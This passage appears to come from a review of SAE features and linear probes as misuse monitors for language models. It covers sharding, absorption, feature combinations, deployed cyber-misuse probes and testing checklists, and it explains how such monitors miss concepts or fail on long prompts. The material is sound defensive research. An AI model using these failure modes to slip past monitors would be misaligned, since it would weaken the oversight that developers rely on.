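Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs, with particular attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of total activation. For each feature, a language model read a description and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It ranked all three correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the others. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

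Zhang and Wang interpret this as hidden polysemanticity in the features that matter most. The difference is small, though, and was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE. A wrong ranking can also result from a poor description of a feature that has only one concept. Zhang and Wang's tests on artificial data are more direct because the concepts are known. In those tests too, dominant features were less likely to be active for only one concept. The results don't show whether the concepts that share a feature are related.

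Zhang and Wang's findings on duplicate features may be more relevant to monitoring. Dominant features were more likely than others to have near-duplicates, which are features with very similar directions. Sometimes the duplicates are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one near-duplicate was active for *the* and the other for possessives such as *whose*. The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations had very similar effects on its predictions.

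Zhang and Wang call a concept sharded when it is split across several features that are active in different contexts. A monitor on one of those features will miss the concept in the contexts covered by the others. About 21.5 per cent of the feature pairs with similar directions were active in largely separate places, so sharding may be fairly common, but Zhang and Wang tested the effects of only one pair in detail.

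An SAE can have these faults even if it rebuilds activations well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. The conference version reports that three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113 classification tasks, warns that how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations may be a poor guide to how useful it is.

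### Combining features

A developer can monitor a concept with several features, raising an alarm either when all of them are active or when any one is. Suppose two features are each active for 95 per cent of target passages and 2 per cent of others, and their errors are independent. Requiring both would catch 90 per cent of target passages and reduce false alarms to 0.04 per cent. Accepting either would catch 99.8 per cent but nearly double false alarms, to 4 per cent.

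Requiring both features to activate works best if their other triggers are different. If one feature responds to weapons and opera and another responds to weapons and gardening, few passages except those about weapons will activate both. Features that unrelated concepts share by accident can therefore be quite useful in combination. Related concepts are more likely to cause problems, because a passage on the history of weapons could easily activate both.

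Zhang and colleagues found that such combinations can help. In an SAE for images, the best single feature for the tench, a fish, had an F1 score of 0.446. Requiring five features to be active together raised this to 0.768. For one-star reviews on Yelp, requiring three features raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Requiring another feature can exclude correct examples as well as false alarms, so adding more does not always help.

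Accepting any of several features is a better remedy for splitting and sharding, because each feature covers some of the cases. A trained probe is more flexible than either rule because it can give each feature a different weight, including a negative weight for a feature that usually indicates a false alarm.

### Monitors in use

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe trained on short prompts could fail on long ones, partly because it averaged the scores of individual tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score 1 and the other 4,950 tokens in a prompt score 0, the average is only 0.01. The researchers therefore developed probes that use the highest scores instead of the average.

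A polysemantic feature can also produce high scores, and this is more likely in longer texts. Suppose a feature is wrongly active for 1 token in 100,000, independently of the others. An alarm based on the highest score in a text would then go off wrongly for about 1 per cent of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens, but for 63 per cent of those with 100,000.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model processes the prompts with intermediate probe scores. In one version, these were only 8 per cent of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the estimates were uncertain.

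In the invented example, a language model used as a second stage like this would have to check only the 990 passages that the feature flagged, about 0.1 per cent of the total. It could probably tell a history of weapons from a set of instructions, so a feature with mostly false alarms might still be useful. But the model would never receive the ten target passages that the feature missed. Absorption could therefore be a more serious problem than polysemanticity for a feature used in this way.

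Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's language model, at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled sections of conversations and set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of the harmless conversations in a separate set. On new test data, it detected 93.1 per cent of harmful sections and flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless conversations.

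With the same threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, this rate would still produce about 56 false alarms for every harmful session. In a separate test with single prompts instead of long conversations, the probe caught only 78.7 per cent of harmful requests.

Alfano and colleagues list seven probes from recent research, including their own and ones from work on Gemini and at OpenAI. None takes SAE features as input. This suggests that developers with enough labelled examples prefer to train a classifier directly on the activations, though it doesn't prove that SAE features can't work.

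### The case for SAEs

A probe can detect only a concept that somebody has thought of and found examples for, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. Zhang and Wang describe an argument by Peng and colleagues that finding such concepts is the main value of SAEs, and that their poor results on known concepts are weak evidence against it. A developer could use an SAE to discover a new concern and then train a probe to monitor it.

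SAEs can also reveal faults in the data used to train a probe. While inspecting SAE features, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless data contained questions, so without this discovery a linear probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless.

SAEs learn without labels, so wrong labels can't affect what they learn. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences in a standard dataset. A vote among three language models on a sample of the sentences differed from the dataset's labels about a quarter of the time. On those sentences, the SAE feature matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did.

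Anthropic also reported a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting misuse related to biology. It used each feature's highest activation across the prompt instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of the datasets. Their share fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

The researchers who reported negative results still see some value in SAEs. Smith and colleagues expect them to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and say that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has considerably reduced absorption. But both teams note that simpler methods, such as reading the texts that score highest on an ordinary probe, can often find the same faults in a dataset that SAEs find.

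### Checks before relying on a feature

Before testing a feature, a developer should decide what counts as the target and how serious a miss or a false alarm would be. Many false alarms are acceptable when the feature selects text for a second check, but not when it blocks replies. The developer can then choose a threshold on one set of data and measure errors on another.

A feature's description isn't enough to show which concept it tracks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although a language model had described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. A high score can also be misleading. Another feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

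To measure how often a feature misses its concept, the developer needs examples chosen without using the feature. They should cover different subtypes of the concept, languages, writing styles and lengths of text. If a weapon feature detects 90 of 100 examples, its true detection rate is probably between 83 and 94 per cent, but it could still miss every crossbow. The rate for each subtype is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

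Measuring false alarms requires much larger samples. Alfano and colleagues calculate that even if a monitor flags none of 3,217 harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.12 per cent. The sample should include ordinary traffic, to find accidental triggers, and harmless text on neighbouring topics, to find related ones. A narrow sample can mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a rule describing the feature for the letter *b* scored 0.93 on the tokens they had set aside for testing, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

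The developer should then estimate how many alarms would be correct given how often the target actually occurs. If too many would be false, the tests for related and accidental sharing can help the developer decide how to respond. A simple filter may be enough for an accidental trigger, while a related one may require a second model that reads the context.

The missed examples can reveal splitting, absorption or sharding. If the same few features are active for most of them, adding those features to the alarm may help. If the misses are spread over dozens of features, a trained probe is probably better. Features with directions similar to the original feature's are also worth checking, even if they are active in different contexts.

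Finally, the developer should train a linear probe on the same examples and compare it with the SAE feature at the same false-alarm rate. The feature may still be preferable if there are too few labelled examples to train a good probe. The developer should retest whichever one they choose when the model or its users change.
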